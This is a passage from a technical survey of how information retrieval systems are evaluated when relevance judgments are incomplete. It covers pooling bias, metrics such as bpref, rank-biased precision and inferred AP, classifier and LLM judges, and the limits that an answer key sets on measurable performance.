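The exact order under the new labels is also uncertain, especially where scores are as close as those of C, F and B. Only one worker judged each pair, and workers may have been wrong a third of the time. On 46 of the 500 queries, the preferences were circular (passage 1 beat 2, 2 beat 3 and 3 beat 1), so there was no single winner. The candidates came mostly from the eleven pooled runs, which may put the other five runs and any later system at a disadvantage. Covering the whole development set this way, with all 16 runs, would have cost over $34,000.

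### Why it matters how the label was chosen

Labelling one relevant passage per query could be enough if the choice of passage favoured no system. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, tested this on D-MERIT, a dataset in which they tried to label every relevant passage. Each query describes a group, such as camouflage artists of the First World War, and a passage is relevant if it shows that someone or something belongs to the group. They took the groups from Wikipedia's list pages, followed links to find candidate passages and had the language model GPT-4 decide which were relevant. The dataset has 1,196 queries with about 50 relevant passages each.

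They then kept one relevant passage per query, treated the rest as irrelevant, and ranked twelve search systems by recall in the top 20. The error rate is the share of system pairs whose order differed from their order in the ranking with all labels.

| How the one label was chosen | Error rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.2% |
| Most-linked article | 15.1% |
| Shortest passage | 15.1% |
| Longest passage | 22.8% |
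| First relevant passage found by one of the systems | 19.2% on average |

One random label per query ranked the systems almost correctly, although it left out about 98% of the relevant passages. Labels chosen by a search system were six times worse. QLD, another word-matching system, came first among the remaining systems when BM25 chose the labels, but last when any of four neural or partly neural systems chose them. System-chosen labels put 17% of pairs in the wrong order even when the two systems' true scores differed clearly (p below 0.01).

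Randomly selecting passages to label is rarely practical. Rassin and colleagues estimate that an assessor would have to read about 16,000 random MS MARCO passages to find one relevant to a given query. Dataset builders therefore have to use a search system to find candidates, as MS MARCO did with Bing, which biases the labels toward passages that system ranks highly.

One limit of D-MERIT is that its queries have many answers, while a typical MS MARCO query has one answer that several passages may state. Another is that GPT-4's decisions matched a human rater's only 85% of the time. But D-MERIT's coverage seems good. On 23 queries, Rassin and colleagues pooled the top 20 results from the twelve systems and found 346 relevant passages, of which D-MERIT already included 311. D-MERIT included 990 relevant passages for the same queries, so the pool had missed most of them.

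### Touché 2020, where BM25 stayed ahead

Neural systems' low scores on old labels are sometimes accurate, as with Touché 2020, a collection of 382,545 arguments from debate websites. Neural systems repeatedly did worse than BM25 on it. The labels seemed an obvious explanation, because the pool contained only the top five results from twelve runs, and most of the teams had used word matching.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models*, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) tested whether missing labels explained the neural systems' low scores. They cleaned the collection by removing titles and dropping texts of fewer than 20 words. Annotators with debating experience then judged the 1,064 results in the systems' top tens that had no labels, and found about 78% of them relevant.

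| System | Hole@10, original | nDCG@10, original | After cleaning | After new judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.6% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 66.3% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 69.2% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 71.4% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 77.8% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

Every neural system's score at least doubled, and TAS-B's more than quadrupled, but BM25 still finished 0.067 ahead of the best neural system. Most of BM25's results had also been unjudged, so it gained 0.318 from the new judgments alone, nearly as much as the neural systems' 0.341 to 0.378. The original scores were far too low for every system, but they correctly ranked BM25 first. They ranked the neural systems less accurately, since DRAGON+ moved from third among them to first.

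BM25 had a real advantage on this task. Debate sites are full of posts that repeat the question in the title and say nothing in the body. When the query was whether social security should be privatised, DRAGON+'s top result was a post with a matching title whose entire text was "Pass". Before the cleaning, just over half of TAS-B's top ten results were both under 20 words and irrelevant or unjudged, compared with 0.8% of BM25's. Judging more documents can't help a system that retrieves posts like these. The annotators agreed only modestly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), as is common for judgments about arguments, so the final scores are not precise to the three decimal places reported.

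Incomplete labels sometimes lower the older system's score more than the neural system's. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines questions about long documents in which the same fact appears on several pages but the benchmark credits only one. On 46 such questions, crediting every equivalent page raised the rate of correct first results from 19.6% to 43.5% for BM25, the older system, and from 43.5% to 56.5% for ColQwen2, a neural system that reads page images. ColQwen2 still led, but by 13.0 percentage points instead of 23.9.

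The size of the effect also depends on the collection. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) applies the leave-out-uniques test to six families of search system instead of single teams. Ten pairs of systems swapped places on TREC-COVID and eight on a set of financial questions. No pairs swapped on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries where the families mostly found the same passages. In *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding laboratory protocols, adding relevant paragraphs from a pool of near misses left the order of systems largely unchanged.

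### Reasoning models on a pool that neural systems built

The pools of the 2019 Deep Learning track included neural runs, so they were fair to the neural systems of the time, but not necessarily to later ones. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, built a ranker that writes out its reasoning about each passage before deciding whether it answers the query. On the track's official judgments, it did much worse than older neural rankers. The researchers then judged all 295 top-ten results that had no official judgment or had counted against a system.

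| System | Hole@10 | Unjudged results found relevant | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoT5 3B | 8.8% | 19 of 38 | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| RankLLaMA 7B | 3.9% | 12 of 17 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| RankLLaMA 13B | 3.9% | 12 of 17 | 0.772 | 0.769 |
| Rank1 7B | 16.5% | 61 of 71 | 0.661 | 0.786 |
| Rank1 14B | 17.7% | 66 of 76 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Rank1 32B | 18.1% | 69 of 78 | 0.660 | 0.801 |

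Judging the previously unjudged results moved the largest Rank1 model from 0.112 behind the best RankLLaMA to 0.032 ahead. Scoring those results as wrong had penalised Rank1 more than the older rankers, because it had more of them and a higher proportion were relevant.

These judgments are weaker evidence than the blind ones on TREC-COVID because Rank1's developers made them. The developers also reviewed only results that had lowered a system's score, so they could correct passages wrongly marked irrelevant but not those wrongly marked relevant. But such corrections affected about 6% of the results for every system, so they can't explain why Rank1 alone rose so far. The final lead is small for a test with 43 queries, but the original deficit was clearly an error. Weller and colleagues point out that the re-judging of TREC-8 used no model larger than BERT, an early transformer, and they call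 for new tests of old collections.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had two new annotators per query rejudge documents from the same track instead of filling holes in the judgments. The annotators often disagreed with the original assessors, but the order of systems stayed similar, with a tau of 0.897. However, some rankers based on large language models or trained on their output often dropped several places. A ranker can thus lose credit for relevant passages that nobody judged and gain credit for matching one assessor's opinions, and its official score doesn't separate these two effects.

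A benchmark's labels can miss most of the relevant passages. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) re-examined parts of MS MARCO, Natural Questions and a third benchmark, using the results of 25 search systems. Two language models debated each passage, and people decided the cases where the models still disagreed. The original labels covered 6,976 relevant passages, about a fifth of the total known after the new process added 29,824.

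### Chatbots and search agents

Language models now often run searches or answer from search results, and missing labels affect their scores too. A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents should decline when they don't contain the answer. As a shortcut for scoring this, evaluators can assume that a set of results without a labelled document doesn't contain the answer. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this assumption with four search systems of increasing quality on 858 conversational questions. Of the result sets with no labelled document, 28% contained the answer anyway for the weakest system, rising to 45%, 68% and then 72% for the strongest. With a good search system, this method mostly rewards a chatbot for declining questions it could have answered.

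Language models judged which result sets contained the answer, and they may have been too generous to documents on the right topic. Kochergin and Konovalov also counted the result sets that held a near-verbatim copy of a labelled document, which requires no judgment. These made up 1.6% for the weakest system, 16.4% for the third and 9.5% for the strongest. In another check, a small language model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly from the supposedly useless results, but only 1% without documents. The pattern also appeared, less strongly, on a benchmark with human labels, where the share rose from 23% to about 40%.

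A search agent is a language model that runs many searches in a row and decides what to look for next. When one is tested on the live web, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the agent and how much to the search engine, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides a fixed set of documents that human annotators checked. It has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents, with an average of 6.1 labelled as evidence for each question. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses it to score both the agent's final answer and the documents it retrieves. The answer score depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one, so relying on an unlabelled document doesn't lower it. The retrieval score counts a document as evidence only if it is labelled as evidence for that question, however closely it relates to the subject.

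The second score has the same weakness as any reference pool. The benchmark also includes documents meant as distractors, but *From Crawled to Published* (2025) leaves them out of its tests because nobody can verify that they don't help answer a question.

Agents don't always search more widely than the search systems they use. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) measures how well agents find the papers listed as inspirations for a piece of research. The agents rarely found a listed paper that wasn't already among the underlying search system's candidates, and about half of the listed papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. The agents also dropped many of the listed papers they retrieved. Counting listed papers shows how many known answers the agents missed, but not whether they found other useful papers instead.

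## Methods for scoring answers nobody has judged

Judging the missing documents corrected the scores of ANCE and Rank1, but it takes assessors' time, and new assessors may not apply the same standard as the original ones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score a new system from the existing judgments, or from a few extra ones. Most of these methods replace the rule that unjudged documents count as wrong with a different assumption.

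In the A-to-F example, counting unjudged documents as irrelevant ranks the weak system above the strong one. Assessors have marked A, B and C relevant and x and y irrelevant, but have not judged D, E and F, which are also relevant. The weak system returns A, x, B, y, C and the strong one returns D, A, E, B, F. If unjudged documents count as irrelevant, the weak system's average precision is 0.756 and the strong system's is 0.333. Their true values are 0.378 and 0.833.

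### Scoring only the judged documents

The simplest alternative is to delete the unjudged documents from a system's ranking and score the condensed list that remains. The weak system returned no unjudged documents, so its average precision stays at 0.756. The strong system's list shrinks to A and B, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2)/3, or 0.667. It still scores lower because it gets no credit for D, E and F and is penalized for missing C, but the gap narrows from 0.422 to 0.089.

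Condensing works well if a system's judged results are a fair sample of all its results. Otherwise, it can score the system far too high. For example, a list of twenty unjudged junk pages followed by A, B and C would get a perfect 1.0.

Bpref, short for binary preference, also ignores unjudged documents. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, designed it to depend only on how often a system ranks a judged irrelevant document above a relevant one:

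bpref = (1/R) × sum over the returned relevant documents of (1 − n/R)

Here R is the number of known relevant documents, and n is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above the relevant one, up to a maximum of R. For topics with very few relevant documents, Buckley and Voorhees used a variant, bpref-10, that divides n by R + 10. A later version divides n by the smaller of R and N, where N is the number of judged irrelevant documents. The three versions disagree about the example:

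| Version | n is divided by | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| bpref-10 | 13 | 0.923 | 0.667 |
| Later version | 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

In the later version, the weak system scores 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C, which averages 0.5. The strong system scores 1 each for A and B and 0 for C in every version, since it returned nothing that an assessor had marked irrelevant. The later version ranks the two systems correctly only because the example has so few judged irrelevant documents. If there were a third one anywhere in the pool, N would equal R and the systems would tie. Real topics usually have many more judged irrelevant documents than relevant ones, so a tie is more realistic.

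Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref-10 by deleting judgments at random from three TREC collections and checking whether the order of the runs changed. On TREC-8, Kendall's tau with the original order stayed above 0.9 until only a quarter of the judgments remained. On the noisiest collection, it stayed above 0.9 until only half remained. The order generally changed more under average precision and the other standard measures.

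Random deletion makes judgments incomplete but not biased, so this test is weak evidence of how well bpref scores a new kind of system. According to Buckley and Voorhees, bpref requires that relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rank in a system's list be equally likely to be in the pool. The strong system breaks this condition because every document in its list that is missing from the pool is relevant. Buckley and Voorhees warned that a good, "sufficiently novel" system might break it, and they wanted more research before anyone relied on bpref to score such a system.

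Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, ran a harder test by reducing the number of pooled systems and pooled documents instead of deleting judgments at random. Condensed lists had done better in earlier experiments with random deletion, but under these biased conditions they were not necessarily better than counting unjudged documents as wrong. Condensed average precision still generally did better than bpref.

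### Reporting an interval

Rank-biased precision, which Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, introduced, is based on a reader who moves from each result to the next with a fixed probability p. A result's weight is the chance that the reader gets that far, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1:

- Rank-biased precision = (1 − p) × sum over relevant results of p^(rank − 1)
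- Residual = (1 − p) × sum over unjudged results of p^(rank − 1)

The first formula gives the lowest possible score, and adding the residual gives the highest. With p = 0.8, the first five ranks have weights of 0.200, 0.160, 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, and all later ranks together have the remaining 0.328. The weak system has relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 5, so its minimum is 0.410. Nobody knows what it would return below rank 5, so its maximum is 0.738. The strong system has known relevant documents at ranks 2 and 4, for a minimum of 0.262. Its residual includes D, E and F as well as the later ranks, so its maximum is 1.0.

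The intervals, 0.410 to 0.738 and 0.262 to 1.0, overlap, so we can't tell from the existing judgments which system is better. These intervals require no assumption about whether unjudged documents are relevant, so they remain valid for a system unlike any earlier one, although such a system will tend to have a wide interval.

The weights also show that D is the document to judge first. Over the five results shown, the weak system scores exactly 0.410. If D is relevant, the strong system scores at least 0.462, which puts it ahead whether or not E and F are relevant. Judging only E or only F couldn't establish that the strong system is ahead.

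Average precision can't provide such a guarantee because it depends on R. The weak system's true score is half its measured 0.756, even though it returned no unjudged documents. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues found the same problem with nDCG in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*. Suppose the only known relevant document has grade 1 and a system ranks it second, below an unjudged document. The usual lower and upper limits are both 0.63, because the pool has no other relevant grade to assign to the unjudged document. If that document is actually grade 2, the ranking is perfect and the true score is 1. nDCG does have limits that are always correct, but they often run from about 0 to 1.

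In exchange for its guarantee, rank-biased precision gives scores that are harder to compare across topics. With p = 0.8, a perfect ranking scores only 0.488 on a topic with three relevant documents, so topics with many relevant documents count for more in an average.

Intervals also leave many comparisons undecided. Fröbe and colleagues removed the documents that only one research group had contributed to ClueWeb12, a web collection, then used nDCG intervals to compare that group's runs with the others on each topic. When they declared a winner only if the other run's score lay outside the interval, 99.8% of their verdicts were right, but they recovered only 54.7% of the true orderings. They recovered 86.6% when they counted unjudged documents as wrong.

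In *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, Park says that researchers often disregard the residual once they average scores over many queries. Park works out how the uncertainty is distributed if every unjudged document is equally likely to be relevant. In the example, again counting only five results, the strong system's expected score passes the weak system's once that probability exceeds 36%. The actual share varies widely. About 25% of the unjudged results from three neural systems on TREC-COVID proved relevant, compared with 78% on Touché 2020. The strong system would be behind at 25% and ahead at 78%, so the choice of a single probability largely determines which system scores higher.

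### Judging a random sample

Instead of judging a whole pool, assessors can judge a random part of it and estimate the rest, much as pollsters do with voters. Yilmaz and Aslam (2006) wanted an estimate of average precision itself, because bpref's value drifts away from average precision as judgments become scarcer. Their short paper *Inferred AP* introduces inferred average precision, which estimates the precision at each rank k where a sampled relevant document appears:

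estimated precision at k = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (share of the documents above rank k that are in the pool) × (share of the sampled documents above rank k that are relevant)

The first term counts the relevant document at rank k, and the second estimates how many documents above it are relevant. If the sample includes none of the documents above rank k, the last share is set to one half. Inferred average precision is the mean of these estimates over all the sampled relevant documents, counting any that the system did not return as 0.

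Suppose the pool includes both systems' results, which makes eight documents (A to F, x and y), and assessors can judge only four. If they draw A, D, F and x, the strong system's estimate is 1.0 and the weak system's is 0.333. If they draw A, B, C and x, the estimates are 0.583 and 0.8, which ranks the systems in the wrong order. Across all 70 possible samples, the strong system scores higher in 63, the weak one scores higher in 6, and they tie in one. The average estimates are 0.78 and 0.36, close to the true 0.833 and 0.378, but the strong system's estimate ranges from 0.30 to 1.0 depending on the sample.

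Random sampling treats systems fairly on average, but it needs a large sample or many topics to give a precise result. In stratified sampling, assessors judge a larger share of the documents at the top of the rankings, often all of them, and a smaller share further down. This reduces the uncertainty because chance has less influence on the documents that matter most to the score. Each relevant document counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so one from a group in which assessors read one document in ten counts as ten.

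These methods depend on the strong system's documents being in the pool before sampling. If the system arrives later, D, E and F could not have been sampled. Inferred average precision treats documents outside the pool as irrelevant, so the scores return to 0.756 and 0.333. Fröbe and colleagues point out that stratified estimates have a similar problem, because a newly retrieved document may have no known selection probability. Evaluators could fix this by drawing a random sample from the new system's unjudged results, but they would need assessors again. Capture-recapture estimates the total number of answers from the overlap between independent searches, but it doesn't identify which unjudged documents are relevant.

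### Measuring the bias and adding it back

If evaluators know how much a pool typically underrates a new system, they can add that amount to its score. The leave-out-uniques test can estimate the amount by measuring how much a pooled run's score drops when the answers only it found are removed from the pool. Webber and Park (2009), in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, object that this assumes the new system resembles the pooled ones.

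That assumption failed badly for the unusual AQUAINT run. Correcting for the collection's average loss of 3.2% would have raised the run's score only from 0.202 to about 0.209, far below the 0.266 it scored when the pool included the documents it had found.

Webber and Park propose that assessors fully judge the results of every system, old and new, on a common set of topics. The evaluators then measure the new system's bias on those topics and use it to correct its scores on the older topics. Suppose the A-to-F topic is in the common set. The strong system's precision at 5 is 0.4 under the old judgments and 1.0 under full judging, so its correction is +0.6. The weak system's correction is 0. If the strong system scores 0.2 and the weak system 0.6 on an older topic, their corrected scores are 0.8 and 0.6, which puts the strong system ahead.

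In experiments that resampled TREC data, the method markedly reduced the error in scores. It measures each system's own bias on the common topics, so it can work even for a very unusual system, provided the bias is similar on the old topics. That assumption is reasonable for an average over many topics but risky for a single topic, because pools miss far more correct answers on some topics than on others. Each new system also needs its own round of judging, but only on the common topics.

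Later methods try to avoid this extra work. In *Splitting Water*, Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury (2015) base the correction on the effect of merging the new run with the pooled runs. They also calculate an indicator of whether a run needs correcting, which can help identify a good run that is very different from the runs used to build the pool. The method reduced errors in scores and rankings on fifteen TREC collections. *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?* (2017) adjusts scores separately for each topic because the number of relevant documents varies so much. But without new judgments, neither method can distinguish an unusual run full of relevant documents from an equally unusual run full of irrelevant ones.

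### Bootstrapped estimates

Bootstrapping means drawing repeated random samples from existing data to see how much a result could vary. Fröbe and colleagues apply it to nDCG by repeatedly guessing grades for the unjudged documents:

1. For each unjudged document in a system's top results, draw a relevance grade at random. The probabilities are an average of two mixtures of grades, one from the whole pool and one from the system's own judged results.
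2. Find a judged document with that grade that the system did not return, and let the unjudged document take its place in the pool. If there is none, use the next lower grade available.
3. Calculate nDCG, then repeat the process, usually 1,000 times. The most common score is the estimate, and the 95th percentile can serve as an upper limit.

The exchange in step 2 keeps the number of documents at each grade constant, so the best possible score stays the same and the estimates remain comparable with older systems' published scores.

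In the example, three of the five judged documents in the pool are relevant (60%), and both of the strong system's judged results are relevant (100%). Each unjudged document therefore has an 80% chance of drawing a relevant grade, the average of the two rates. The strong system returned every document judged relevant except C, so only one of D, E and F can receive that grade. The method works down from the top of the ranking, so D receives it in 80% of the rounds, which gives the strong system an nDCG@5 of 0.967. This correctly puts it ahead of the weak system, which scores 0.885. The strong system scored only 0.498 when unjudged documents counted as wrong. But the calculation never uses the content of D, E and F, so it would give the same result if all three were irrelevant.

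Fröbe and colleagues tested the method on three of the neural systems from the TREC-COVID study. The correct scores for these systems were known from the extra judgments. They had to recreate the runs, so some figures differ slightly from the originals.

| System | Unjudged counted as wrong | Unjudged dropped | Bootstrapped | After judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
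| ColBERT | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |
| Best first-round TREC-COVID run | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Bootstrapping came within 0.012 of the correct score for ANCE and ColBERT. It was less accurate for TAS-B because so many of that system's unjudged results were poor. Dropping the unjudged results put TAS-B ahead of the best original run, although its correct score was 0.124 lower than that run's. The bootstrapped estimate kept TAS-B behind that run but was 0.078 too high. On topics where between a quarter and half of TAS-B's results were unjudged, counting the unjudged results as wrong gave the correct score of 0.597, while bootstrapping gave 0.847 and dropping them gave 0.875.

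Corrections can also make the order of systems worse. For three other collections, Fröbe and colleagues left out one research group at a time and ranked the runs using the remaining judgments. The last three columns give Kendall's tau between the resulting order and the order under the full judgments. Robust04 consists mainly of news articles.

| Collection | Unjudged documents that were relevant | Counted as wrong | Dropped | Bootstrapped |
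|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 4% | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.966 |
| ClueWeb09 | 20% | 0.821 | 0.610 | 0.716 |
| ClueWeb12 | 33% | 0.646 | 0.786 | 0.814 |

On ClueWeb09, the ordinary rule of counting unjudged documents as not relevant ranked the runs most accurately, even though a fifth of those documents were relevant. Bootstrapping helped on the other two collections. Someone evaluating a new system doesn't know in advance what share of its unjudged results are relevant, or whether a correction will help.

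### Classifiers trained on the existing judgments

A classifier can use the contents of unjudged documents to predict whether they are relevant. In 2007, Büttcher and colleagues trained one for each topic on the documents that assessors had already judged, then used it to predict the relevance of the others. This method was more accurate than bpref and other methods, especially when the collection had many judgments but they were strongly biased against some systems. The result is encouraging because a new kind of system is likely to face a large, biased pool.

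In the example, the systems' scores depend on which missing documents the classifier recognises. If it recognises all three, both systems get their true scores. If it recognises only D, there are four known relevant documents, and average precision is 0.567 for the weak system and 0.688 for the strong one. If it recognises only F, the strong system scores 0.4 and still ranks below the weak one.

Büttcher and colleagues' classifier used the words in each document, giving rare words more weight. So it could miss relevant documents that used different vocabulary from the judged ones, such as the documents that only the unusual run found on AQUAINT. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) add in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that the classifier did not work well when evaluators scored results far down the ranking.

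Gienapp and colleagues start instead from monoT5, a neural ranker already trained on many queries to recognise relevant text. For each topic, they train a small set of additional weights on one assessor's judgments and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They want the classifier to fit that topic very closely, which developers normally avoid, because it only has to reproduce that assessor's idea of relevance on that topic. These single-topic classifiers would be useless as a general search system, so a developer can't easily use the same model both to rank documents and to judge the ranking.

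To imitate new systems, they kept the judgments from a few runs on Robust04 and the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, and had the classifiers label the documents that only the other runs had retrieved. They compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking from the full human judgments using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 if the two rankings are identical. The correlation exceeded 0.94 overall. As few as 128 human judgments per topic improved on counting unjudged documents as wrong, and further judgments brought smaller gains. With only three or four runs in the pool, the correlation was still around 0.95 if each topic had enough training examples. The advantage over counting unjudged documents as wrong shrank as the pool grew.

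A second test kept 256 randomly chosen human judgments per topic from the 2020 track. Scoring only the first ten results made the comparison harder:

| How the missing judgments were filled | Correlation, first 10 results | Correlation, first 50 results |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Classifier trained on 128 judgments | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Classifier trained on 256 judgments | 0.89 | 0.97 |

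The best scores for language models that judged documents from instructions alone were 0.84 and 0.87. Adding eight judged examples from the topic to the instructions made little difference, with best scores of 0.85 and 0.87.

The classifiers still depend on new relevant documents resembling documents that the assessor accepted or that monoT5 already identifies as relevant. These experiments test that assumption only weakly, because the "new" systems were existing runs from the same tracks, and the second test removed judgments at random instead of removing those for documents that one kind of system found. Gienapp and colleagues also trained only on topics with many relevant documents, with a minimum of 100 on Robust04 and more than 50 on the other two collections in the first test. Both Deep Learning collections come from MS MARCO, the source of monoT5's training data. On Robust04, which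 doesn't come from MS MARCO, only 70% to 75% of the documents that the classifiers labelled relevant were relevant, so a new system could gain credit for wrong answers.

Rank1 would be a better test, because most of its unjudged results were relevant. Nobody has shown that a classifier built on monoT5 would recognise those documents. Evaluators can check this by having people judge a random sample of a new system's unjudged results and comparing those judgments with the classifier's labels. If they adopt the classifier's labels, they need to rescore the older systems too, since each new relevant document increases R for every system.

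## Language models as judges and the ceiling an answer key sets

Single-topic classifiers need an assessor's judgments on a topic before they can label anything. Given only instructions, a general language model can read a topic and a document and grade the document's relevance. If such an LLM judge were as good as an assessor, evaluators could use it to judge every result of a new system.

### Filling the gaps with a model's judgments

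Microsoft's Bing has reportedly used language models to label relevance since late 2022 (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*). Microsoft's researchers chose the wording of the instructions by comparing the model's labels with feedback from real searchers. They found the model more accurate than outside workers, and they still check its labels against those of trained assessors. Microsoft released no software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues built an open-source version (2024, *UMBRELA*). *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2024) examines using models to label only the unjudged documents in conversational search collections.

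The best-known test is from TREC 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's usual manual judging with three procedures that used UMBRELA, a language-model judge. The model did all the judging in the first, filtered passages before people judged them in the second, and produced labels that people edited in the third. Across 77 runs from 19 teams, Kendall's tau between the fully automatic and fully manual rankings was 0.89, and adding human work to the model's labels did not raise it. The queries were new, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

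A tau of 0.89 is about as high as Parry and colleagues found between rankings based on different people's labels. The TREC study concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judging for comparing runs.

In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026), people judge the top three documents from each run, and a model labels the rest of each run's top ten. The model can learn from the human judgments in two ways. Either its instructions include a few documents that the assessor marked relevant, or another copy of the model first reads those documents and writes down what makes a document relevant to the topic.

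Otero and Parapar tested every pair of runs for a statistically significant difference in average precision, once with the full human judgments and once with the mixed ones. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the two sets of test results, which is 1 if they all match and 0 if they match no better than chance.

| Who labelled the documents below the top three | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
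|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.732 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Model with instructions only | 0.609 | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Model shown two relevant documents | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.706 |
| Model given written criteria | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.785 |

The model's labels were worse than no labels on all three collections when it had only instructions. When it also had guidance from the assessor's decisions, its labels clearly helped on the two collections of short passages but not on TREC-8, which has long documents. The model was small (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), and a stronger one might do better. But the runs came from the same evaluations that supplied the pools, so the experiment doesn't show how the mixed judgments would treat a new kind of system.

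### The ideal-ranking theorem

Soboroff, who also co-wrote the 2024 TREC study, argues against using language models this way. Searching and judging are the same task, because both involve predicting which documents are relevant. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, developers would build it into a search engine, and its own labels would then give that engine a perfect score.

The formal part of the argument is a short theorem. A key marks some documents in a set as relevant to a topic, and every other document, judged or not, counts as irrelevant. If a measure reaches its maximum when all the relevant documents come before all the irrelevant ones, as average precision does, then no ranking can score higher than the ideal ranking, which lists the documents the key marks relevant and then the rest.

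To prove this, suppose some ranking scored higher. It would need a relevant document near the top that the ideal ranking lacks there. If the key marks that document relevant, the ideal ranking already has it near the top. Otherwise, the measure counts it as irrelevant, and moving it up cannot raise the score. The other ranking can therefore at most tie.

A system that improves on the key therefore scores below one that copies it. Soboroff concludes that "We cannot measure a system that is better than the relevance judgments." The limit applies to human keys too, and Soboroff regards most reports of "super-human" benchmark scores as measurement error. But a human key sets the limit at human performance, which search researchers were aiming for anyway. When a model writes the key, the limit is that model's performance, and many of the systems under test already contain that model or a newer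 one. When a better model appears, its improvements count as mistakes under the old key.

Soboroff and two colleagues had seen an extreme case in 2001. They picked documents at random from TREC pools, labelled them relevant and rescored the runs, which made the best systems look like the worst. Other researchers later traced this to how many systems retrieve each document. In TREC-8, 11 systems on average had retrieved a relevant document and three an irrelevant one, so the random labels in effect rewarded systems for returning popular documents. The best systems scored badly because they, like the worst, return documents that others don't.

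A model can still judge systems fairly if it has information about relevance that they lack, for instance from training on an assessor's decisions for the same topics. The classifiers trained on existing judgments have this advantage, and so does the model in hybrid pooling when it sees the assessor's decisions. According to Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges are also often preferred to prompted frontier models because they perform better at a smaller size and are less prone to common biases. Soboroff warns that a trained judge can lose its advantage over the systems it evaluates if a later system outperforms it or was trained on the same judgments.

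Some benchmarks can show a system outperforming people, because the people taking the test did not write the answer key. For example, a model can beat most candidates in a standardised exam, but it can't score above the exam's key.

### When a flawed key still ranks systems correctly

The theorem limits how high a system can score. Evaluators usually care more about which of two systems is better, and they can still determine this correctly with a key that contains errors. The simplest case is a set of yes-or-no questions where a system's score is the share of its answers that match the key. Let s be the system's error rate, e the key's error rate, and j the share of questions on which both are wrong.

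The system and the key match when both are right or both are wrong. They are both wrong on a share j. They are both right on a share 1 − s − e + j, where adding j makes up for subtracting the shared errors twice. The score is the sum of the two:

- Agreement with the key = 1 − s − e + 2j

If the errors are independent, j equals s × e, and the formula becomes (1 − e) − s(1 − 2e). As long as e is below one half, a system with fewer errors still gets a higher score, but errors in the key shrink the differences between scores. When e is 10%, the differences are 80% of their true size, so a system with 2% errors scores 88.4% and one with 8% errors scores 83.6%.

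The order can change if a system tends to be wrong on the same questions as the key. All the systems in this table face a key with 10% errors:

| System | True accuracy | Errors shared with the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the key | 90% | 10 of 10 points | 100% |
| 8% errors, mostly shared | 92% | 6 of 8 points | 94% |
| Perfect system | 100% | none | 90% |
| 2% errors, independent | 98% | 0.2 of 2 points | 88.4% |
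| 8% errors, independent | 92% | 0.8 of 8 points | 83.6% |

The system with an 8% error rate, 6 points of which it shares with the key, scores higher than both the system with 2% errors and the perfect one. In general, a worse system scores higher than a better one when its shared error rate exceeds the better system's by more than half the difference in their total error rates. A score above 1 − e is also a warning sign, because a system can only reach it by sharing more than half of its errors with the key.

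Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the order can reverse completely. Suppose a judge's answers serve as the key and every system under test is right wherever the judge is right. Each system then makes only mistakes that the judge also makes, so j equals s and the score is 1 − e + s. A system that makes more errors therefore scores higher. This condition has some empirical support, since earlier research on classifiers found that a better classifier is mostly right wherever a worse one is right.

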